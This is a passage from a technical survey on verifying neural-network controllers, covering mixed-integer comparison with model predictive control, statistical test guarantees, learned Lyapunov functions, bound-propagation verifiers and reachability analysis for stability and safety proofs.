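These inequalities force $y = a$ when $\beta = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $\beta = 0$, so writing them for every unit describes the whole network exactly.

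The MPC law has a similar description. Its optimality conditions are linear except for the requirement that each constraint either holds with equality or has a zero multiplier. Let $s_i = W_i + S_i x - G_i z$ be the slack of constraint $i$, the distance by which the plan $z$ stays clear of it. For a large enough constant $M$, the inequalities

$$0 \le \lambda_i \le M\beta_i, \qquad 0 \le s_i \le M(1-\beta_i)$$

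express the same choice, and the values of the $\beta_i$ spell out the active set. For the hand-solved controller there are two such variables, one for each input limit, and their possible combinations give the three rows of its table.

A program that contains both descriptions can search for the state with the largest difference between the two inputs, which is the worst-case approximation error:

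$$\bar e = \max_x \; \lVert u_{\mathrm{NN}}(x) - u_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x) \rVert_\infty .$$

Each combination of 0-1 values corresponds to an overlap between an activation region and a critical region. The solver uses branch and bound to avoid checking every combination. It first lets the 0-1 variables take fractional values, which leaves a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the error. It then fixes one variable, first at 0 and then at 1, and computes a bound for each case. Whenever a case's bound is below an error already found at some state, the solver discards every combination in that case.

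If the constant $M$ is too small, the program excludes some states and may miss the worst one, but if it is too large, the solver runs into numerical trouble. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) computes suitable values by first solving auxiliary problems.

### Thresholds for linear plants

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, extended the two guarantees to linear plants with any number of states. The optimal MPC cost $V$ takes the place of $|x|$. Under the exact MPC, $V$ shrinks at every step by at least some factor $q < 1$. The network's error shifts the next state slightly, and this raises $V$ by at most $s L_V \bar e$, where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$ and $s$ accounts for how strongly the input acts on the state. Hence

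$$V(x^+) \le q\,V(x) + s L_V \bar e .$$

Let $c$ be the largest level for which all states with $V(x) \le c$ respect the state limits, and choose a slower rate of decrease $\rho$ between $q$ and 1. The condition on the error is

$$\bar e < \zeta = \frac{(\rho - q)\,c}{s L_V} .$$

If it holds, the state converges to the set where $V$ is at most $c\,\bar e/\zeta$.

Near the target no constraint is active, and the MPC applies a linear law $u = Kx$. The powers of the closed-loop matrix $A + BK$ then shrink at least as fast as $\varsigma \lambda^k$ for some $\varsigma$ and some $\lambda < 1$. If the error is zero at the target, convergence to the target follows when the Lipschitz constant of the error is below

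$$\vartheta = \frac{-\lambda \ln \lambda}{s' \varsigma},$$

where $s'$ again accounts for the effect of the input. For the hand-solved controller, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\varsigma = s' = 1$, which gives $\vartheta \approx 0.35$. The true limit is $1/2$, so the general formula rejects some networks that it could have accepted.

The two results can be used together only if the set that the error bound guarantees lies within the region where the MPC is linear. A second mixed-integer program computes the Lipschitz constant. It finds the slope of the MPC law at a state by shifting the state one unit along each axis, keeping the active set fixed, and calculating the change in the input.

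Fabiani and Goulart tried this on two, three and four masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight states and up to three inputs. The networks had 40 to 70 hidden units. They also tried to compute each explicit MPC table and gave up after an hour.

| Case | Regions in MPC table | Time to build table | Largest error (permitted) | Lipschitz constant (permitted) | Time for both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
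| a | 2,235 | 122 s | 0.002 (1.52) | 0.17 (0.19) | 22 s |
| b | 9,161 | 810 s | 0.007 (1.78) | 0.02 (0.21) | 225 s |
| c | not finished | over 1 h | 0.283 (1.00) | 1.49 (0.14) | 1,457 s |
| d | not finished | over 1 h | 0.009 (0.72) | 0.04 (0.12) | 868 s |
| e | not finished | over 1 h | 0.007 (0.71) | 0.001 (0.12) | 1,119 s |
| f | not finished | over 1 h | 0.031 (0.47) | 0.80 (0.10) | 3,497 s |

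All six networks met the error condition, and four also met the slope condition. The networks in cases c and f failed the slope condition, but their costs in simulation were almost identical to the MPC's. Cases d and e are the most encouraging, because a laptop certified each network in under 20 minutes but could not finish either table in an hour.

However, the error thresholds are easier to meet than they look. In cases a and b the permitted error is larger than the largest permitted input, which is 1, so a network that always output zero would pass the error test. It should pass, because damped masses come to rest without control. The thresholds also use $\rho = 0.9999$, which guarantees a decrease so slow that the cost could take about 6,900 steps to halve. The mixed-integer programs compute the network's error exactly, but the threshold depends on $c$ and $L_V$, which Fabiani and Goulart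 estimated numerically, so the proof relies on the accuracy of those estimates.

The same approach works for baselines other than MPC. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) applies it to plants whose matrices vary within known limits, using traditional robust controllers as baselines. In that setting, the worst-case error can be used to guarantee that the state ends up in a bounded set around the target, but not that it converges to the target.

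### Letting a tube absorb the error

Thresholds such as $\zeta$ measure a margin that the MPC happens to have. Engineers can instead design in a margin with tube MPC, treating the network's error as a disturbance. If the worst-case error is no larger than the disturbance that the tube allows for, the closed loop respects all constraints and the state converges to a small set around the target. Once the state is in that set, the controller can switch to a linear law to reach the target itself.

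Schwan and colleagues tested this on a model of a DC-DC power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The model has two states, a current and a voltage, and one input between 0 and 1. They designed a tube MPC that tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 units on 5,000 of the MPC's decisions. The largest error, computed with the mixed-integer program, was 0.073. This is below 0.1, so the guarantee also holds for the network from every state where the tube MPC has a valid plan.

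The tolerance of 0.1 would normally cover distortion from the converter's own switching. The network uses 0.073 of it, leaving 0.027 for everything else. A better imitation would leave more, but networks usually learn by minimising their average error, while the proof depends on the largest one. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) therefore trains a small network, with three layers of eight units and 177 parameters, to reduce a smooth approximation of the largest error. Mixed-integer programs verified this network's error bound to global optimality. The worst-case program also returns the state at which the error is largest, and Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding that state to the training data if the network has to be retrained.

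### Checking directly that the cost falls

A bound on the error treats all errors of the same size alike, but some do no harm. In the middle region of the hand-solved controller, the optimal cost is $1.5x^2$, and it falls whenever $|x/2 + e| < |x|$. For positive $x$ this means

$$-\tfrac{3x}{2} < e < \tfrac{x}{2} ,$$

so an error that pushes the state towards the target can be three times as large as one that pushes it away. The error $e = -x/2$ even improves the controller near zero, since it brings the state to the target in one step. Yet its Lipschitz constant is $1/2$, and the slope test rejects it.

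Schwan and colleagues avoid this by checking the cost itself. Their direct test asks whether

$$V(Ax + B\,u_{\mathrm{NN}}(x)) - V(x) \le -\varepsilon \lVert x \rVert^2$$

for some $\varepsilon > 0$ and every state in a chosen set. The program contains the MPC problem twice, once for the present state and once for the state to which the network leads. The costs are quadratic and one is subtracted from the other, so the result belongs to a class of mixed-integer problems that solvers usually find much harder than linear ones.

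A related test uses the shifted-plan argument. It checks whether there is a valid plan that begins with the network's input and whose cost exceeds the optimal plan's by less than the cost of the current step. If there is, shifting this plan proves that $V$ falls, as it does for the MPC. This condition is somewhat stricter than the direct test, but the solver checked it faster.

A second network imitates an ordinary MPC for the converter, without a tube. Its worst-case error was 0.24, nearly a quarter of the input range, so a tolerance of 0.1 would have ruled it out. Both cost tests nevertheless confirmed that it is stable. On a prototype converter, it settled within 2.33 milliseconds and respected the limits on current and voltage.

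The drawback is that these tests don't immediately identify the states from which the network succeeds, because the state might leave the chosen set even though $V$ falls throughout it. Schwan and colleagues can prove convergence from a smaller set, but that set turned out to be very conservative for the converter. The tube guarantee covers every state for which the tube MPC has a plan.

They also compared the direct test with the thresholds of Fabiani and Goulart on a double integrator with a ten-step horizon. An error below 0.1673 guarantees convergence to some neighbourhood of the target. Convergence to the target itself requires an error below 0.0010 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. The second error threshold is much lower because the state must reach the zone where the MPC is linear. That zone contains the states with a cost of up to 1.1, while the full set extends to a cost of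 180, and $0.1673 \times 1.1/180$ is about 0.0010.

Sufficiently large networks met the threshold of 0.1673, but none met 0.0010, and their Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too high. The direct test proved convergence to the target for many of the same networks, including some too small to meet even 0.1673. It failed for networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 units, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to chance in training. The two sets of results probably differ largely because a double integrator, unlike the damped masses, does not come to rest without control.

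### How solving time grows

Each ReLU unit in the network and each inequality in the MPC problem adds a 0-1 variable. In tests by Schwan and colleagues, the time needed to compute the worst-case error for the converter grew exponentially with both the number of layers and the number of units per layer. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 20 steps also increased the time, because each step adds inequalities. Computing the worst-case error was faster than testing the cost for small problems but slower for larger ones, even though the cost tests belong to the harder class.

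Adding states does not by itself add 0-1 variables, and Fabiani and Goulart found that solving time depended only weakly on the number of states but strongly on the number of inputs. Finding the largest error took 13 seconds in case a and 225 seconds in case b, which differs mainly in having a second input.

Schwan and colleagues concede that in the worst case their method scales worse than computing the explicit MPC table. Both the solving time and the size of the table can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, but the solving time can also grow exponentially with the number of units in the network. The method's advantage is that branch and bound can discard many regions together, whereas the table must include every region. That advantage depends on how good the bounds are.

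### Tightening the bounds

The encoding of a ReLU unit uses the limits $l$ and $h$ on its input. Very loose limits can still give a correct encoding, but they slow the solver. Suppose a unit's input is 0, so its true output is 0. If $l = -1$ and $h = 1$, a fractional $\beta$ of one half allows an output of up to 0.5. If $l = -10$ and $h = 10$, it allows up to 5. These overestimates add up over the layers, so the solver can discard very few cases. Tight limits may also show that a unit is always on or always off, in which case it needs no 0-1 variable.

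Bound propagation takes the least computation to get limits, by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. Another method takes more computation because it solves two optimisation problems for every unit, one for its smallest possible input and one for its largest. These problems can be mixed-integer programs, which give exact limits, or linear programs that allow fractional values and give looser limits. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compared the methods on a plant with four states and two inputs. They trained 100 deep networks, with six layers of 10 units, and 100 wide ones, with a single layer of 60, and allowed an hour for each problem.

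| Problem | Networks | Limits from | Average time to find limits | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | Deep | Intervals | 0.04 s | 67 |
| Worst-case error | Deep | Mixed-integer programs | 5.5 s | 73 |
| Worst-case error | Wide | Intervals | under 0.01 s | 19 |
| Worst-case error | Wide | Mixed-integer programs | 0.3 s | 25 |
| States reachable in four steps | Deep | Intervals | 0.03 s | 76 |
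| States reachable in four steps | Deep | Linear programs (tightest version) | 85 s | 96 |
| States reachable in four steps | Deep | Mixed-integer programs | 1,126 s | 100 |

Tightening the network's limits brought a modest gain for the worst-case error. The MPC problem has a horizon of nine steps and about 108 inequalities, so it adds more 0-1 variables than the network's 60 units do, and tighter network limits don't help with the MPC variables. Even with exact limits, the problem remained unsolved after an hour for more than a quarter of the deep networks and three quarters of the wide ones.

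The reachability problem is to find how far the state can get in a given direction within four steps. It contains four copies of the network and no MPC, and tight limits helped far more here. For the deep networks on which every method could solve the problem, the average solving time fell from 996 seconds to 6. Finding the exact limits took more time than it saved for a single direction, but engineers can reuse them for every other direction in which they want to bound the state. Every method could solve the problem for all the wide networks, although these had been harder than the deep ones in the worst-case error problem.

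### Testing on random trajectories

When a mixed-integer program takes too long to solve, or the plant is nonlinear and the encoding isn't exact, engineers can settle for a statistical guarantee. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) start with a nonlinear plant and a robust MPC that tolerates input errors up to a chosen size $\eta$. They train a network to imitate the MPC, then simulate the plant under the network from random starting states. At every state in a run, they compare the network's input with the MPC's. The run passes if the difference never exceeds $\eta$ before the state reaches the terminal set, where a simple controller can take over.

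Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, turns the share of passing runs into a guarantee. If a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ runs passes, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ the true probability of passing is at least

$$\tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}} .$$

The probability in such a statement refers to a new run from a random starting state, and the confidence refers to the random choice of test runs. Guaranteeing a probability of 99% with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 runs, even if all of them pass, and a probability of 99.9% takes about 2.6 million. Each run also requires solving the MPC problem many times. Schwan and colleagues put the computing time for Hertneck and colleagues' example at roughly 500 hours for a probability of 99%.

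Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary here because it allows for the largest possible variance. If every run passes, a direct calculation gives the same 99% guarantee with only 459 runs, since a controller with a true pass probability below 99% would pass all 459 less than 1% of the time. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance. That variance is small when almost every run passes, so far fewer runs are needed for a given guarantee.

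The guarantee has two other weaknesses, both unrelated to the inequality. It applies to the distribution the engineer sampled, so it may not hold if faults or unusual conditions bring the plant into states that were rarely sampled. The confidence level also assumes a single test of fixed size, but Hertneck and colleagues enlarge the sample if the network fails and eventually retrain it. Each new attempt gives an inadequate network another chance to pass by luck, so a strict version would have to divide $\delta$ among the attempts.

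Networks can also have trouble passing the test. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019), which applies an improved version to a robot arm, explains that guaranteeing an error bound for all states is difficult, especially with deep networks. According to a review, *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), one team found the test hard to pass at high probability levels, although its network worked well in practice and ran 200 times faster than the original controller.

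At this stage, Karg and Lucia stopped comparing the network with MPC and tested only whether it kept the plant within its limits. For their spring-coupled masses and their pendulum, they simulated 20,000 runs and marked each starting state as safe or unsafe. They then fitted a set around the safe states in two ways. The first set is an ellipsoid that excludes every unsafe state in the sample. The second has a more flexible boundary, fitted with a support vector machine (a standard method for separating two classes of points), and allows a few states to be misclassified. They checked both sets on another 40,000 runs.

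| Plant | Set | Share of MPC's safe starts covered | Unsafe starts inside, in the check | Guaranteed probability of staying within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Ellipsoid | 70.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Masses | Flexible | 98.3% | 1.6% | 96.9% |
| Pendulum | Ellipsoid | 53.3% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Pendulum | Flexible | 83.1% | 1.8% | 95.1% |

The confidence is above 99.9% in every row. No run from either ellipsoid violated a limit, so the guarantees fall short of 100% by 1.5 and 3 percentage points only because the number of runs was finite. This method needs no formula for the plant, and engineers can use a simulator more detailed than the model behind the MPC. But it doesn't cover what happens after a run ends, and Karg and Lucia leave stability out of their scope.

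### Getting the bound from the training data

Some recent methods aim to guarantee the error bound through training rather than check it afterwards. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training to meet an error bound chosen in advance. If the conditions of its theorem hold and the MPC tolerates input errors of that size, the network is stable and stays within the set of states where the robust MPC has a valid plan. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* does the same for nonlinear plants and obtains a deterministic guarantee.

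Neither controller can change much between neighbouring samples. If every state lies within a distance $r$ of some training sample, and the network is exact at the samples, then its error is at most $(L_{\mathrm{MPC}} + L_{\mathrm{NN}})\,r$, where the two constants are the steepest slopes of the MPC and the network. For the hand-solved controller and a network that is no steeper, both slopes are $1/2$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires $r = 0.1$. That takes 100 samples on the interval from $-10$ to $10$. With the same slopes and ranges in four dimensions, it would take $100^4$, or 100 million, samples, and each requires solving an MPC problem. The method avoids the 0-1 variables, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the state dimension, which hardly affects a mixed-integer program.

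For general nonlinear plants, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) identifies two remaining problems: efficiently correcting a network's predicted plan so that it satisfies the nonlinear dynamics exactly, and certifying the stability of the resulting controller. It gives conditions for practical stability, meaning convergence to a neighbourhood of the target, like the interval $|x| \le 0.2$ in the hand-solved example. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) compares costs instead of inputs. For controllers that solve a nonlinear MPC problem only approximately, it searches over all starting states in a given set for the largest extra cost that the approximation can cause over a fixed number of steps. Unlike a bound on the input error, this figure lets an engineer judge whether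 a faster controller is worth the performance loss.

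## Can a network be certified when there is no MPC to compare it with?

A controller trained by reinforcement learning, such as the network that turned the InnoCube satellite, does not imitate another controller, so its stability proof cannot build on one. Researchers have to find a Lyapunov function for the network itself. They usually train a second network to be that function, often together with the controller, and then try to prove that it is a valid Lyapunov function. They now do this routinely for nonlinear plants with two to four state variables. It is still possible with six or eight, but the proofs cover a much smaller share of the states that matter.

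### Training on counterexamples

The usual procedure alternates between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the weights of a controller and of a candidate Lyapunov function $V$ until, at every state in a finite sample, $V$ is positive and decreases over the next step. The verifier then searches a whole region, usually a box around the target, for a state that violates either condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its sample and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

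For the plant $x^+ = 3x + u$ on the interval $|x| \le 0.4$, a learner might start from the controller $u = -1.5x$, which leaves the plant unstable, and the candidate Lyapunov function $V = |x|$. The next state is $1.5x$, so the verifier returns the worst violation, $x = 0.4$, from which the state moves to $0.6$. Raising the gain from 1.5 to 2.5 makes the next state $x/2$ and removes every violation. But a flexible network can instead correct the controller only near $0.4$. The verifier then returns a state slightly closer to zero, and the loop between learner and verifier may need many more rounds.

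A controller trained by reinforcement learning is often finished before anyone looks for a proof, and then the learner can change only $V$. If the closed loop has a second equilibrium in the box, as Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aircraft does, no suitable $V$ exists for that box. Training both networks together lets the learner correct the controller as well.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) used this loop to find neural Lyapunov functions for plants such as an inverted pendulum, although their controllers were still linear. Their verifier was dReal, a general solver for formulas about real numbers. It allows a small tolerance around each condition, which makes the question decidable, as *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) explains. Because of this tolerance, dReal sometimes reports a violation when a condition only comes close to failing. The certified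 regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear law that would be optimal without limits.

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) extended the loop to neural controllers. It also replaced the plant's equations with a trained network, so that a mixed-integer program could encode the entire closed-loop system. One of its plants is a planar quadrotor, a drone with six states that moves in a vertical plane. In 10,000 simulated flights, the neural controller brought the drone to a hover 9,996 times, while an LQR did so 8,078 times. The neural controller did better partly because its training took the limits on thrust into account.

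### How a verifier bounds a network

Mixed-integer programs become slow as networks grow, so most recent verifiers use bound propagation instead. The hand-solved controller for $x^+ = x + u$ shows how it works. As a network, its law is

$$u(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{2}+1\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{x}{2}-1\right).$$

Suppose that $x$ can be anywhere in $[0,4]$. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first unit's input lies in $[1,3]$, and so does its output. The second unit's input lies in $[-1,1]$ and its output in $[0,1]$. Adding up the extremes gives

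$$u \in 1 - [1,3] + [0,1] = [-2,1].$$

The true range is $[-1,0]$. The interval is valid but three times too wide, because its lower end combines the first unit's output at $x = 4$ with the second unit's output at $x \le 2$. According to Sosnin and Tsay, this looseness grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

Linear bound propagation keeps $x$ in the formulas. The first unit is on throughout $[0,4]$, so $u = -x/2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x/2-1)$. On this interval the remaining ReLU term lies below the line $x/4$, which joins its values at the two ends. It also lies above $\alpha(x/2-1)$ for every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Hence

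$$-\tfrac{x}{2} + \alpha\left(\tfrac{x}{2}-1\right) \;\le\; u \;\le\; -\tfrac{x}{4}.$$

The right-hand side is at most 0, and with $\alpha = 1$ the left-hand side is always $-1$. The bounds are exact in this small example, but they usually aren't in a larger network, where the choice of slopes affects how tight they are. The CROWN method picks each slope by a simple rule, and its successor α-CROWN tunes all of them by gradient descent.

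Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. With the second unit off, $x$ is at most 2 and $u = -x/2$. With it on, $x$ is at least 2 and $u = -1$. Since $u$ is affine in each case, its range can be computed exactly. For plants with few states, verifiers usually split the box of states rather than the units, which has a similar effect because most units stay on or stay off throughout a small box. Splitting helps plain intervals less. On $[2,4]$ they still give $[-2,0]$, although the true input is always $-1$, because they bound the two units separately and lose the cancellation between their slopes.

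To prove stability, the verifier bounds the change $V(x^+) - V(x)$ over each box by passing bounds through the controller, the plant and $V$ in turn. If the upper bound is negative, $V$ decreases everywhere in the box. If it isn't, the verifier splits the box, unless it has found a state in it where $V$ fails to decrease. Halving every side of a box gives 4 smaller boxes for a plant with two states and 256 for one with eight.

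In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with dReal on two-state plants. They used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound and handles many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, taking about 4 seconds on one oscillator where dReal took almost 11 hours.

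### What a finished proof covers

When the loop ends, $V$ falls at every state in the box. The state can still leave the box, as with the cost tests of Schwan and colleagues, so engineers pick a level $c$ such that all states with $V < c$ lie inside the box. The state cannot leave this smaller set because $V$ cannot rise to $c$.

In discrete time the state moves in jumps, so it could jump over the edge of the box to a point where $V$ is also below $c$. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, rule this out with a margin around the box that is wide enough to contain every possible next state. They choose $c$ below the smallest value of $V$ in that margin.

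Fitting a level set inside a box leaves part of the box uncertified. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) give the example of a two-state plant whose state shrinks by 10% at every step, with $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. No trajectory that starts in the square from $-1$ to $1$ leaves it, but the largest circle inside the square covers only 79% of its area. They instead check that, for every state in the box, either $V$ is at least some level $\rho$, or $V$ falls and the next state is still in the box. The certified set is then the part of the box where $V < \rho$, which can extend to the edges.

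The new condition is also less restrictive, since $V$ no longer has to decrease at states outside the certified set. This was decisive for the planar quadrotor, where a simple search found violations of the old condition throughout training, probably because the box contained states from which the controller could not recover.

Yarbrough and colleagues report certifying the whole box. Their programs test whether $V$ is positive and falling in every activation region, but not whether the state stays in the box. Unless something else ensures that it does, convergence follows only for starting states in a level set of $V$ that fits inside the box.

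Every method has trouble at the target, where the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero. With the hand-solved controller and $V = |x|$, the next state in the middle region is $x/2$. If a verifier bounds $V$ separately at the current and next states on an interval $[a,b]$, its upper bound on the change in $V$ is $b/2 - a$, which is negative only when $b < 2a$. Any interval containing zero fails, and the intervals would have to keep shrinking as they approach zero. Verifiers therefore leave out a small region around the target. Its radius is about $10^{-2}$ for the tool LyZNet, $10^{-4}$ for the tool Fossil and $10^{-6}$ for Yarbrough and colleagues.

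With a hole, the proof no longer shows convergence to the target. Li and colleagues make the hole a level set of $V$, so they can still prove that every trajectory from the certified set enters the hole in finite time and stays there. A separate argument can complete the proof of convergence. For a controller that levitates an iron ball, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal away from the target and the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop near it.

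Some early results also show that a mistake in the set-up can undo a proof. Li and colleagues found that the controllers in *Neural Lyapunov Control* do not output exactly the input needed to hold the plant at the target. The target is therefore not a resting point, and the claimed convergence fails. Later designs rule out this error by subtracting the network's own output at the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) reported a certificate for a six-state model of a vertical take-off aircraft. Yang and colleagues found that the verification program had skipped parts of the box, and that the method failed on that plant once the error was corrected.

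### Why the loop may not end

Each repair can create new violations between the samples, and Dai and colleagues saw this get worse as the number of states grew. Their loop took 8 seconds for a pendulum and about 16 minutes for the planar quadrotor, but it had not finished after five days for a quadrotor with 12 states. An alternative that reduces the single worst violation directly, without collecting samples, took 66 hours on the 12-state quadrotor. They suspect that the loop overfits to its samples but call the comparison inconclusive.

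The loop also depends on where it starts. Li and colleagues ran it without any preparation on a cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart with four states, and on the planar quadrotor. It failed in every run. They then added a first stage based on a theorem by Zubov. The theorem describes a function that rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the exact edge of the region of attraction. One such function is

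$$W(x) = \tanh\left(a \int_0^\infty \lVert \phi(t,x) \rVert^p \, dt\right),$$

where $\phi(t,x)$ is the state at time $t$ after a start at $x$. The integral adds up the state's distance from the target over all future time, much as the optimal cost does in MPC. It is finite if the state converges fast enough, and infinite if it never converges. Training $V$ to resemble $W$ tells the learner which states lie inside the region and which outside, so it can sample both and enlarge the box as the region grows.

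Every run with both stages succeeded. The first stage alone produced controllers that all passed a test on simulated trajectories, but none passed the formal check, and a determined search found violations in every one.

Finally, the verifier may run out of time even when no violation exists. During training, Yang and colleagues search for violations by gradient ascent from random states, which takes little computation, and they run the full verifier only after training. This made larger plants feasible, but verifying the planar quadrotor still took 1.1 hours.

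### Training networks that are easy to verify

A network that satisfies the conditions everywhere can still be hard to verify if $V$ falls only slightly at states where the bounds are loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses certified training, which trains on the bounds themselves. Bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, so gradient descent can lower the guaranteed upper bound on the violation just as it lowers an ordinary training error.

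Their learner works with boxes instead of sample points and splits every box whose bound is still too high. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during 1.5 hours of training. By the end, 95.6% had passed, and the verifier settled the rest by splitting them further. The training also has to reward a large region of attraction, because otherwise it could meet the conditions by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

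The table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues. Each percentage is the certified volume divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues used. In the rows marked "sensor only", the controller does not receive the state. A second network, called an observer, estimates it from the pendulum's angle or from six lidar rays, and $V$ must also depend on the estimation error, which adds dimensions.

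| Plant | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues | Time | Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 41% | 33 s | 88% | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 51% | 39 s | 58% | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, sensor only | 4 | 27% | 94 s | 52% | 5.3 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.06% | 1.1 h | 1.0% | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, sensor only | 8 | 0.0007% | 8.9 h | 0.11% | 0.8 h |

The times for certified training are for a verifier that starts from the boxes left over from training. Without those boxes, the verifier did not finish the last row within 12 hours.

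Volumes exaggerate differences in high dimensions. The certified region in the last row grew 164-fold, but that is a factor of only 1.9 in each of eight directions. Similarly, 1% of a six-dimensional box has the same volume as a box with sides 46% as long. So the regions are not as small as the percentages suggest. Still, the sensor-only quadrotor has a guarantee only if it starts very close to level flight, because even the whole box allows just 0.1 metres of height error either way.

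Li and colleagues later obtained much larger regions for continuous-time plants. The cart-pole's region was about 330 times the previous best, or roughly four times larger in each direction. The proof took 21 hours. The rate at which $V$ changes is the product of its gradient and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. For the planar quadrotor the region grew about 150,000-fold, but convergence was not proved, only tested by a search that found no violations.

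Yarbrough and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by using a ReLU network for $V$ and listing its regions. The gradient of $V$ is constant inside each region, so the verifier only has to bound the nonlinearity of the plant, including its controller. It can check that $V$ is positive by evaluating $V$ at the corners of the regions. For an inverted pendulum whose controller has two layers of six units, they found and verified a Lyapunov function in 11 seconds, while three competing tools took between 5 and 12 minutes. Their hardest controlled plant is a two-link robot arm with four states and a controller with four layers of 64 units. A Lyapunov network with three layers of 14 units took 53 minutes, and none of the other tools succeeded. The comparison is inexact because the tools use different networks and two of them search for a region of attraction instead of checking a given box.

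Their tool can also enumerate the regions of much larger networks. It listed 6.4 million regions of a reinforcement-learning network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes, but this test did not include a stability proof.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli simplify the verifier's job in a different way, by choosing forms of $V$ that are positive whatever the weights are. One of them, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network or PLNet, is built so that

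$$\tfrac{\mu^2}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 \;\le\; V(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{\nu^2}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

for constants $\mu$ and $\nu$ that the engineer sets. Only the fall in $V$ is left to verify. On a pendulum with a controller of 177 parameters, the PLNet passed the verifier in the first round in all five runs, while an ordinary ReLU network needed 5.4 rounds on average. It also certified about three times the area within the training box.

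A plain quadratic $V$ also passed in the first round. On a path-tracking vehicle, the quadratic certified more than twice as much area as the PLNet after the verifier had extended the box beyond the training region. So a more flexible certificate is not always better, even for a neural controller.

The problem is now standard enough to appear in a public contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which verifiers must prove the stability of a neural controller for the planar quadrotor. As in the work of Dai and colleagues, the benchmark uses a network in place of the plant's equations.

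### Safety without convergence, and finite time

When convergence is too hard to prove, engineers can use a barrier function to prove that the state never leaves a safe set, though this doesn't prove that the state gets closer to the target. For example, the controller $u = 0$ never moves the state of the plant $x^+ = x + u$. The function $2 - |x|$ is therefore a valid barrier for the safe set $|x| \le 2$, even though the state never gets closer to the target.

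In continuous time, as with the ReLU barrier functions described earlier, the condition only has to hold at the edge of the safe set. Li and colleagues could not prove convergence for the planar quadrotor, but they did prove that $V$ decreases throughout a very thin band where its value is just above 0.2. A state that starts with $V$ below 0.2 therefore stays below 0.2, though even this weaker guarantee took 58 hours to prove.

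Reachability analysis computes where the state can be after each step. From $[0,4]$, the hand-solved controller brings the state into $[0,3]$ after one step, $[0,2]$ after two and $[0,1]$ after three. To compute these sets, the verifier has to treat the controller and the plant together. Adding the range of $x$ to the exact range of $u$ gives $[-1,4]$, because this combines the state 0 with the input $-1$, which the controller applies only at states of 2 or more. The next step gives $[-2,4.5]$, so the computed set grows while the true one shrinks. Linear bounds on the whole expression $x + u$ give the exact set for the first step, $[0,3]$.

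Such a result covers only a fixed number of steps, which may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as docking. It extends to all later times if the reachable set lies inside the starting set, as $[0,3]$ does here, but this proves only that the state stays there. Proving convergence as well requires the reachable set to end up inside a region where another proof applies, just as an MPC plan has to end in the terminal set.

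| Method | What it proves | What it lacks compared with the MPC design proof |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Lyapunov function | Convergence from a level set, usually to a small hole around the target | A region known in advance; a proof that survives retraining |
| Barrier function | The state never leaves a safe set | Convergence |
| Reachability analysis | Where the state can be during a fixed number of steps | Any statement about later times, unless the set closes on itself |

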